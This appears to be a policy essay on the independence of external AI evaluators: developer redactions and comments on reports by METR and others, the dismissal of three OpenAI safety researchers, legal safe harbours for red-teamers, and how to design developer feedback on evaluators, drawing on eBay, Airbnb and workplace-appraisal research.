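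A comment can identify a factual error, a defined piece of confidential information, or only a finding that the developer dislikes. To tell which, the evaluator can ask the developer to name a sentence and say either what is false in it or what secret it gives away. Some invented examples:

| Comment | What it identifies | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| "You counted 50 attempts, but 10 of them crashed when our servers went down." | A factual error | Check the logs, correct the number and recalculate the result |
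| "This figure tells competitors how much computing we used for training." | A confidential item | Remove the figure, say so, and say whether the conclusion depends on it |
| "'Inadequate' is unfair to a team that worked very hard." | An unwelcome finding | Keep the word and offer to print the company's reply |
| "The section on monitoring gives the wrong impression." | Nothing yet | Ask which sentence is wrong, and why |

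Vague comments like the last one are awkward, because an evaluator who wants to be agreeable can satisfy them only by softening something.

The developer's motive doesn't matter for this test, since a company that hates the verdict may still be right about the crashed attempts. But comments that each pass the test can together make a report misleading. Suppose an evaluator has six pieces of evidence that a safeguard fails and four that it works, and the developer declares five of the six confidential. Each request might be legitimate, yet readers would see one piece of evidence against the safeguard and four in its favour. So the evaluator should also ask whether someone who read only the edited report would reach the same conclusion as someone who read the full one, with about the same confidence. If not, the evaluator should say so in the report, even if it can't explain why.

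### The report on the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI affected METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face break-in well before there was a draft to comment on. According to Reuters, the investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The gaps may have been innocent, but if the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have written their report from less complete records.

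OpenAI then redacted non-public information and commented on the draft. METR and Redwood said they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Changes to emphasis and tone are hard to classify because they usually neither correct a fact nor protect a secret. If an author moves a finding from the first page to the ninth, far fewer people will read it, even if the wording stays the same. But someone who was there may rightly say that a draft makes a minor problem sound major. Readers have to take METR and Redwood's word that the edits were harmless. Their claim is more credible because they volunteered that they had made the edits. A published list of the changes, with OpenAI's reason for each, would have made it more credible.

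They also said they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. Reuters does not report any threat from OpenAI.

Their worry was only partly selfish, because the public would lose if a harsh report led the next company to investigate its own accident in private. But this concern has nothing to do with whether a sentence is true, and it nearly always favours the milder wording. The report is therefore probably somewhat gentler than it would have been if developers could not refuse them access, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

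### METR's assessment of Anthropic

When METR assessed how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The investigators had seen internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, spending on AI agents, and historical figures on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods. They had also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

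In return, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had used this power and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits, in the German version of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

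METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so readers can't see what changed METR's understanding or judge how likely it is to change again.

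Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic had not revealed exactly what was driving the speedup because the information was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

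Both reasons concern the harm of disclosure rather than the verdict, and there is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to control the verdict. METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion, even though it was embarrassing for a company about to sell shares. But it isn't obvious which verdict Anthropic would have preferred, since rapid acceleration may alarm regulators but may also attract investors.

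The weakness of the arrangement is that "all non-public information" is open-ended. A company with such a broad right could remove whatever it found inconvenient, and readers would have to trust that it hadn't. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress should want to see the full version, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A less confrontational option would be to have a second evaluator read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it supports METR's public conclusions.

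In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Although METR can say whether its conclusions depend on a paragraph that Anthropic removed, it can't say whether a document it never received would have changed them.

### What the terms allow

METR had worked under several other sets of terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Anthropic shared its risk report with and without its planned redactions, so METR could comment on whether they were appropriate on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions in a later report in a similar way. This seems a good use of an evaluator, because the public can't compare the two versions.

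A developer can avoid such a comparison by summarising its evidence instead of publishing it with redactions. When METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that weren't public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether omitting this material was appropriate.

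For the pilot study of AI agents inside four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control. METR stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, but it could not make a similar statement about Anthropic in November.

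Embedded evaluation made control over publication more important, because evaluators would see much more. In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of the two said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

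Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

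The terms compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot study of four developers, May 2026 | Non-public evidence | Whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed something, and whether the findings depended on it |
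| METR's employee-level access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether METR thinks it was justified |
| New evaluators at Anthropic | Potentially anything, since Anthropic approves the report | Not stated |
| OpenAI's description of its practice, October 2026 | Confidential information | Whether OpenAI made major redactions |

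Anthropic used two of these sets of terms with METR at the same time. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported the narrow list of permitted redactions on 15 October, three weeks before METR published its heavily redacted assessment. McCandlish said the assessment had begun well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. The narrower terms will therefore first be tested when METR wants to publish something about computing or training methods that Anthropic would rather keep secret.

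Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports is understandable, because the company hasn't yet seen how they handle secrets. But new evaluators have the greatest need to prove their independence, and they can't do that with a report that Anthropic had to approve.

The companies also discussed ways to stop evaluators from leaking secrets to competitors. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators, which would presumably make other employees less frank with them. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this rule covered whole organisations and not only individual staff, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and losing one client could mean losing all of its embedded work.

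The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which had more than 200 signatories by October, asks for much more. Evaluators would have full editorial control, could communicate directly with the company's board, and could disclose disagreements with other evaluators or the company's staff. Developers could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety, and each redaction process would have a time limit.

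Those grounds are still broad, and Anthropic could probably have defended most of its November redactions as protecting intellectual property or public safety. The time limit would at least stop a developer from delaying a report indefinitely while it decided what to remove.

The letter also asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators, including through lawsuits, for using reasonable methods, discovering information or drawing unflattering conclusions. It doesn't ask for similar protection for a developer's own employees, although it does ask for candid one-on-one conversations with them.

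### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he writes that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised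 concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for breaking its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told the *Wall Street Journal* that an internal investigation had confirmed this. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

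The motive remains in dispute. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. If he is right, his contact with METR may have been only the excuse. Another possibility is that the researchers did break a rule, but OpenAI enforced it more strictly because they were outspoken. To settle this, an outsider would need to know exactly what information the three allegedly mishandled and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same. OpenAI has publicly named a type of misconduct but not the specific information involved, so outsiders cannot check the charge, though employers often have legal reasons for withholding such details.

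According to Mowshowitz, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's track record. Their belief is therefore weak evidence about what happened in these three dismissals.

Whatever the motive, the dismissals may have made employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators. CNBC reported that Balesni said publicly that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is secondhand, but the fear is plausible. It would hurt evaluators because some of the information they need isn't written down. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week, which an evaluator might never discover alone, even with access to every system.

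The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR. OpenAI did not withdraw in the following weeks, and in November it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion with them. It could make that statement more credible by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an evaluator without asking permission. Employees would then know what they could safely share, and the company could cite the list if someone disclosed more than it allowed.

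### Evaluators without a contract

Anyone can test a public AI product without an invitation, but the company can close the tester's account. Many terms of service forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, which researchers have to attempt to find out whether the safeguards work.

In early 2024 the film artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce images very close to frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen's account after he reported his first results, and then banned two more that he opened. The timing suggests retaliation, but Southen was deliberately producing images that might infringe copyright, so Midjourney could also have been enforcing its terms.

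In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who tested their systems in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualified, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal against suspensions. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

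The legal part draws on an established practice in computer security, where many companies promise not to sue people who report vulnerabilities responsibly. The technical part is harder to grant, because someone seeking instructions for a weapon can look exactly like someone testing whether the model would give them. A company that never suspended suspicious accounts would let real attackers through, so it is important to decide in advance who qualifies for protection.

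The proposal has had mixed success since then. In October 2024 the US government declined to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from the law against circumventing digital locks. The Copyright Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts, which the exemption would not have changed. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which calls for standard reports of flaws in AI systems and a way to send them to every affected developer. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a model safe-harbour promise for AI companies to adopt.

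The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, went furthest in protecting evaluators. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing personal data, not using their findings to make threats, and following the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta refused. The promise is more specific than anything in the White House accord, but it doesn't oblige a developer to invite the same evaluator back.

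### A working day to find the errors

The EU also regulates how credit-rating agencies show their conclusions to the companies they rate. Under its regulation on credit-rating agencies, as amended in 2013, an agency must inform the company during the company's working hours and at least one full working day before publishing the rating. The original 2009 version required only 12 hours' notice. The agency must include the main grounds for the rating so that the company can point out factual errors. It must also state publicly whether it showed the company the rating before publication and whether it amended the rating afterwards.

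Such a check can correct a large error without settling whether the verdict should change. On 5 August 2011, Standard & Poor's gave the US Treasury a draft announcement lowering the country's credit rating. Within hours, Treasury officials found an error of about $2 trillion in the projected deficits. Standard & Poor's corrected the figure but lowered the rating that evening anyway, and said the error hadn't affected its decision. The Treasury complained that the agency had changed its main reason from economics to politics to keep its conclusion.

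Much of the EU rule would suit AI reports. It invites the company to correct facts but gives it no veto, and the agency can publish on schedule if the company doesn't respond. The public statement about amendments would also have been useful for the Hugging Face report, where METR and Redwood disclosed the changes voluntarily.

One working day would be far too short, though. A rating agency applies a published method mostly to financial data that the company already knows well. An AI developer might have to check a 100-page report against thousands of transcripts and find out whether a tool had failed in some of them. It would also have to look for trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. Perhaps ten working days would be more realistic for a long report, and fewer for a short one. A developer could still misuse the time, for example by raising a series of minor confidentiality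 claims on the last day, so evaluators would need a rule that late claims delay only the passages concerned.

The EU can also enforce its rule, because the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises rating agencies and can fine them. An AI evaluator that put the same procedure in its contract would depend on the developer to honour it.

### Fear without a threat

There is little public evidence so far that developers punish evaluators for harsh verdicts. After METR published its unfavourable review of Anthropic's reasoning in May 2026, Anthropic gave it deep access to internal data in August and employee-level access in October. OpenAI chose METR as an embedded assessor less than three months after the report on the Hugging Face break-in. These examples suggest that one harsh report is not enough to end a relationship. But METR is the best-known evaluator, so people would notice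 if a developer dropped it. A small firm might lose a contract without anyone outside hearing of it.

Fear of retaliation can also influence evaluators when no developer would retaliate. Suppose that a firm gets 40% of its work from one developer and believes that a harsh report would carry a 10% risk of losing it. The expected loss of 4% of its total work gives the firm a reason to soften the report, even if the developer would have welcomed criticism. If evaluators soften their reports in advance, developers have little to retaliate against, so a lack of observed retaliation is weak evidence about how much pressure evaluators feel.

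Suresh Venkatasubramanian described this worry to CNBC from the point of view of an auditor who has published an unflattering report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Both are informed opinions about how evaluators think. METR and Redwood's statement is better evidence, because they admitted that fear of deterring developers had influenced a particular report, and the admission did not help their reputation for independence.

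Private reassurance from a developer is unlikely to remove an evaluator's fear of retaliation, since the evaluator can't easily tell whether it is sincere. A contract for the next two engagements, signed before the evaluator reached its first verdict, would do more, because the developer would have to break it openly to retaliate.

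## Designing feedback that is harder to distort

A contract for future work can protect an evaluator from retaliation, but it doesn't make the developer's opinion of the evaluator more accurate. Accuracy depends largely on which questions are asked, when they are asked, who answers them, who sees the answers and how the answers are combined. Online marketplaces have tested several of these choices on large numbers of people, and researchers who study how employees rate their managers have tested others, but none of these tests involved AI evaluators.

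### Questions with answers that someone can check

"How satisfied were you with the evaluator?" is a poor question, because a developer can truthfully answer "not at all" when its only complaint is the verdict. Asking about particular aspects of the work isn't enough, since the NeurIPS authors were just as biased when they rated particular aspects of a review. It is better to ask for claims that someone else could show to be false.

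| Vague question | Checkable question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Were the methods sound? | Which correct answers did the evaluator mark as wrong, or the reverse? | The task, the answer key and the model's answer |
| Was the evaluator consistent? | Did the evaluator change the harness after agreeing the plan, without disclosing it? | Version records and the report |
| Was the evaluator punctual? | Which agreed dates did the evaluator miss, and had you given it access on time? | The contract and emails |

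A developer that resents a verdict can still search hard for mistakes, but it can't easily make a false claim that an answer key is wrong, because someone will check it. These questions do less to prevent flattery, since a developer that wants to stay friendly can leave the list of mistakes empty. To make that harder, the collector (whoever gathers the feedback) could pick 30 tasks at random and ask the developer whether the evaluator scored each one correctly. A false "yes" would then be as easy to expose as a false "no". A sample of 30 with no errors is still limited evidence, because an evaluator that scores 9% of its tasks wrongly has about a 6% chance of producing one.

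Asking whether an evaluator was "useful" can also mislead. The consultancy ERM regularly surveys companies about the agencies that score their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. In *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025), which had 386 respondents, companies found EcoVadis the most useful agency. ERM explains that large companies use EcoVadis to assess suppliers, so a good score helps a supplier win and keep customers. That benefit is little evidence that the score is accurate. An AI developer might likewise find an evaluator useful because its approval impresses customers.

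Some comments in ERM's survey are easier to act on than the scores. One respondent complained of seeing "the same responses scored differently year over year". An outsider could check that complaint by comparing questionnaires from two years, but couldn't check a quality score of three out of five.

The main drawback of checkable questions is that someone has to check the answers. The questions also leave out matters of judgement, such as whether an evaluator tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, and evaluators might neglect whatever the questions omit. A developer can sometimes turn a judgement into a prediction, for example that the model would solve at least five more of the evaluator's tasks with ten times the token budget. A second party could then test this by rerunning the tasks with the larger budget.

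### Asking before the verdict

A developer can't hold a verdict against an evaluator before learning it, so the collector could ask for feedback in three stages. Before testing starts, the developer comments on the plan, including the tasks, harness, budget and scoring rule. When testing ends, but before seeing the verdict, it reports how the evaluator carried out the plan. After the verdict, it may point out factual errors in the report but can't change its earlier answers.

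Suppose a developer agrees in March that ten attempts per task are enough, then objects in May, after a bad result, that the evaluator should have used three. The developer may have learned something in between that justifies the change, but it now has to explain what, because its March answer shows that it changed its mind.

Jaeho Kim and two colleagues proposed a similar procedure for conferences in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*. Authors would first see only the milder parts of each review (the summary, strengths and clarifying questions). They would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper and whether the questions showed careful reading. The conference would then release the weaknesses and scores, and authors could no longer change their ratings. The meta-reviewers who decide on the paper would see these ratings and the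 reviewer's average across several papers, so a single vengeful author's rating would count for less.

Kim and colleagues expect that some reviewers would pad the list of strengths to please authors, and suggest a length limit. They would also exempt reviewers of papers so weak that an honest reviewer could find little to praise. They don't report a trial of the procedure, so it is unclear how much bias it would remove. The timing would have to be strict, because the NeurIPS authors were biased even though they had seen only the reviews and not the conference's decisions.

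The procedure's biggest gap is that authors never rate a review's criticisms, where accuracy matters most. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is the reasoning from the test results to the verdict. A developer can judge that reasoning only after reading it, so at that stage the collector should probably accept only reports of specific errors.

A developer giving early feedback can still react to the verdict it expects. A company that suspects its model can break into networks might praise a weak test plan and call a rigorous one excessive. Once testing begins, many developers can see the results as they come in, particularly if an embedded evaluator runs the tests on the company's computers. In those cases, only the comments on the plan would be made before the developer has seen any results.

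### Choosing who answers

Different people at a developer see different parts of an evaluation. An engineer can say whether a tool crashed, and a contracts manager knows which dates the two sides agreed on. An executive who is waiting to release the model may know little about either and care most about the verdict. Some respondents to ERM's survey said that executives' pay at their companies depends partly on ESG ratings, which gives those executives a similar interest in the result. It would be better to put each question to the person who saw the relevant events, and to leave out anyone whose bonus depends on the release date.

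Asking more people at the same company adds less information than it seems to. They may all have heard about the verdict in the same meeting. If the errors of k raters have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.5, five employees are worth about 1.7 independent raters, and a hundred employees are still worth slightly less than two. Each developer should therefore count once in any average, however many of its staff respond.

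The collector could also ask people who rely on the verdicts, such as customers, insurers and governments. ERM surveys investors separately from companies, and the two groups disagree about some agencies. ERM's *Rate the Raters* reports that investors ranked MSCI, EcoVadis and RepRisk as the three most useful. Companies had ranked RepRisk tenth out of 13. RepRisk looks for reports of misconduct in outside sources and ignores what companies publish about themselves, which may help explain why investors like it more than companies do. ERM also thinks companies tend to give high rankings to the agencies they know well.

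Investors' trust in ESG ratings has fallen since 2023, while companies' average trust has risen from 2.86 to 3.12 out of 5. But only 50 companies rated their trust in 2023, compared with 234 in 2025, and ERM says a more international group of respondents may explain some of the rise.

Users of AI evaluations can say whether a report answered their questions, but they can't tell whether a tool failed during the test. Asking users as well as developers for feedback would mainly help to identify evaluators that are popular only with the companies they examine.

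### How eBay dealt with retaliation

Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay posted each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left problematic ratings (negative, neutral or later withdrawn), the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. The two sides' ratings were also more strongly correlated when the seller rated second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35).

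Retaliation was rare, occurring in less than 1.2% of the transactions in which both sides left a rating. The fear of it did more damage, because unhappy buyers kept quiet or waited for the seller to rate first. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions, but in a sample of American transactions, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were problematic.

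The researchers considered two remedies. With blind ratings, eBay would reveal neither side's rating until both had submitted one or the deadline had passed. With one-sided ratings, eBay would keep the open system but also let buyers rate sellers in more detail. Sellers would not be able to see these detailed ratings individually or respond to them.

They tried both remedies on 192 students, who traded in a simulated auction market for 60 rounds. In each round, the winning bidder paid the seller, who then chose the quality of the product to deliver, from 0 to 100%. Each student used only one of the three rating systems.

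| | Open ratings | Blind ratings | Open plus one-sided ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | about 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | about 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance that a seller with a score of 10 delivers at least 90% quality | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Change in the gains from trade, compared with open ratings | | +16%, not significant | +27% |

Both remedies made a good score more informative. But fewer people left ratings when they were blind, since a seller could no longer encourage a buyer to respond by complimenting the buyer first. RentACoder, a site where clients hired programmers, had a similar result when it switched to blind ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, and the programmers received fewer ratings.

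eBay chose the one-sided system and introduced it in spring 2007. Buyers could now score sellers from one to five on the accuracy of the description, communication, speed of shipping, and shipping charges. eBay published only the averages, and only after a seller had received at least ten ratings. When buyers left an open negative rating, the probability of a negative rating in return was 0.468. When they left the lowest detailed score behind a positive open rating, it was 0.004. The two groups of buyers may have differed in other ways, but with a gap this large, sellers evidently seldom identified their hidden critics.

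An AI evaluator and the developer that rates it judge each other, so each can react to the other's judgement. If the evaluator saw a bad rating before finishing its report, it might make the report harsher in revenge or milder to make peace. Whoever collects the feedback could hold the developer's comments on the plan and the testing until the evaluator had submitted its report, then release both together. But either side could still retaliate in their next project.

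### Airbnb's experiment with simultaneous reviews

Before 2014, Airbnb also published reviews by guests and hosts as soon as it received them. It then tested a system that hid each review until both sides had written one or until two weeks after checkout (Boston University, *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*). *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) compared users under this system with a control group whose reviews appeared immediately.

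Hiding the reviews led people to write more of them, unlike in the eBay laboratory experiment. Fradkin and colleagues attribute this to people wanting to see what the other side had written and to make their own review visible. Users also retaliated less and returned fewer compliments, and ratings were lower as a result.

Fradkin reports in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that these more candid reviews had no detectable effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. Another Airbnb experiment, which gave guests an incentive to write reviews, also produced no benefit. The extra reviews were more negative than ordinary ones but less closely related to quality.

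Anyone who collects feedback on AI evaluators should not take a drop in the average rating as proof that developers have become more honest.

### Private ratings that became public

Simultaneous ratings can still drift upward. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market that already used them. The share of freelancers who received the top rating from their employers rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Judging by the tone of their written comments, employers had become more satisfied, which explains part of the rise. But the same sentences came with higher scores in later years, and the researchers estimate that employers' lower standards caused more than half of the rise.

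The platform then asked employers for a second, private rating, which neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Over the following ten months, average private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% had publicly given four or five stars.

After those ten months, the platform began showing the private ratings to future employers, combined in batches so that freelancers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which rating. The ratings immediately started to rise, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. At that pace, the average would have reached the maximum in about seven years.

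Some employers may not have trusted the batching to keep them anonymous. Others had told the platform in surveys that they didn't want to harm the freelancer, and anonymity doesn't remove that concern. Filippas and colleagues conclude that ratings tend to become less informative when they have consequences for the people being rated. They also say standards keep slipping because, once most people get five stars, a four seems insulting and raters are reluctant to give it.

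An engineer might similarly hesitate to give a small nonprofit evaluator a low score if the score could end its funding. Reports of checkable facts should inflate less than scores, because the number of dates an evaluator missed doesn't depend on how other evaluators are rated. Developers could still stop reporting missed dates out of kindness, which is a reason to take dates and other routine facts directly from the records.

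### Rating a manager by name

AI developers and evaluators, like employees and their managers, have to keep working together, so employees' ratings of managers are in some ways a closer comparison than ratings between strangers on eBay. In a 1994 study, the management researcher David Antonioni found that employees who signed their ratings scored their managers higher than those who answered anonymously. Managers preferred to know who had said what, while employees preferred anonymity.

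People soften a bad rating when they know they will have to deliver it. *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) describes experiments in which students played a supervisor and rated a fictitious subordinate. When the subordinate had performed poorly, students who expected to give that person feedback were more lenient. Seeing the subordinate's self-rating also made them more lenient, and the combination produced the highest ratings. So a developer should give its feedback before it reads the evaluator's own account of how the project went.

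Having to justify a rating can also make it more accurate, depending on who the rater answers to. In *Effects of Rater Accountability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 students rated performance in a simulated office, and those who had to justify their ratings in writing to the experimenter were more accurate. The experimenter had no stake in whether the ratings were high or low, whereas a manager would prefer high ones. Doyle, in *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, distinguishes accountability that encourages appeasement from accountability that encourages accuracy.

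This suggests that developers should sign their feedback and justify it to a neutral collector, who keeps their names from the evaluator. The collector could then ask for logs and notice if one developer kept making false claims, which it couldn't do if the feedback were fully anonymous.

Hiding the names may lead people to take criticism less seriously. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* reports that when volunteers gave negative feedback, managers changed their behaviour less if it was anonymous. Making feedback compulsory reduced this problem, perhaps because managers could no longer dismiss the critics as a few malcontents. Requiring every developer to respond after every evaluation would also keep the collector from hearing mostly from those with a grudge.

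Discussing feedback also seems to help. *A Five-Year Study of Upward Feedback* found that managers improved more when they discussed the previous year's ratings with the people who had given them, though managers who hold such meetings may already be keener to improve. An evaluator could still meet all its clients together to discuss a combined summary, so that no client had to reveal which complaints were its own.

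### Why anonymity is weak with few developers

Suppose that an evaluator's public profile shows an average of 4.0 from three ratings. A fourth developer responds, and the average becomes 3.25. The first three ratings add up to 12 and all four add up to 13, so the new rating was 1.0. More generally, if the average moves from A to B when the nth rating arrives, the new rating is

$$nB - (n-1)A$$

The evaluator presumably knows which project has just ended, so it can tell who gave the 1. Rounding the average to 3.3 wouldn't help, because no other whole-number rating would produce that figure.

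Publishing ratings in batches hides individual ratings better than publishing them one at a time. If a profile with three ratings stayed at 4.0 until four more developers had responded, and then changed to 3.57, the evaluator could work out that the four new ratings added up to 13. That might mean one 1 and three 4s, or three 3s and one 4. But an evaluator that got on well with three of the four developers might still guess who was unhappy, and if all four had given a 1, the evaluator could work out each developer's rating from the new average.

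Batches also take time to fill. An evaluator that completes four projects a year would need two and a half years to reach eBay's minimum of ten ratings. In the meantime, it might use the same broken answer key with every client. The collector should therefore pass on reports of factual errors immediately and hold back only scores and opinions. A report of a broken task will often reveal which developer found it, but a developer risks much less by reporting a wrong answer key than by calling an evaluator incompetent.

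Another option is to add random noise to the published average, so that nobody can be sure what any one developer said. A standard method from privacy research limits how much changing one rating can alter the probability of any published figure. If the limit is a factor of about 2.7, which is fairly strong protection, and four developers rate on a scale from one to five, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With that much noise, readers couldn't tell a good evaluator from a mediocre one. With 400 developers, the standard deviation would be only 0.014 points.

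Written comments are the hardest feedback to anonymize. A comment like "They lost our logs in the second week of June" identifies the developer to anyone who was there. The collector could check the complaint and pass on a more general version, such as "The evaluator needs a better system for storing logs." The evaluator would then have less detail to learn from and would have to trust that the collector had understood the problem.

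### Comparing ratings of similar verdicts

Even honest and confidential ratings may depend on the verdict. One way to correct for this is to compare evaluators only where their verdicts were about equally welcome. Suppose that evaluators A and B have each received ten ratings:

| | Average after welcome verdicts | Average after unwelcome verdicts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 4.5 (8 ratings) | 3.0 (2 ratings) | 4.20 |
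| Evaluator B | 4.8 (2 ratings) | 3.4 (8 ratings) | 3.68 |

B scored higher than A after both kinds of verdict, but A has the higher overall average because B delivered more unfavorable verdicts. If the collector gives the two kinds of verdict equal weight, A gets 3.75 and B gets 4.10.

The feedback collector needs to know which verdicts were unwelcome to the developer. If the collector asked after the evaluation, the developer could describe a verdict in whatever way made its rating look fair. So the collector should ask at the planning stage which results would delay the release or require extra safeguards, and also which would hurt sales, since the same result may do both.

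With so few ratings, though, B's lead could easily be luck. If individual ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between the two corrected averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{2}\right)+\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{8}\right)} \approx 0.56$$

The difference is 0.35, with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.1. To distinguish a lead of 0.35 from zero, the collector would need about 32 ratings in each of the four groups, or 64 for each evaluator. At four projects a year, that would take 16 years. A finer correction, for example by type of test or size of model, would need more ratings.

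The correction also can't detect undeserved leniency. A developer might be delighted with an evaluator that clears a dangerous model after careless work, just as another might be with one that clears a safe model after careful work. The collector would compare these two evaluators directly, because both verdicts are welcome. Someone would have to repeat some of the tests to find out which verdict was wrong.

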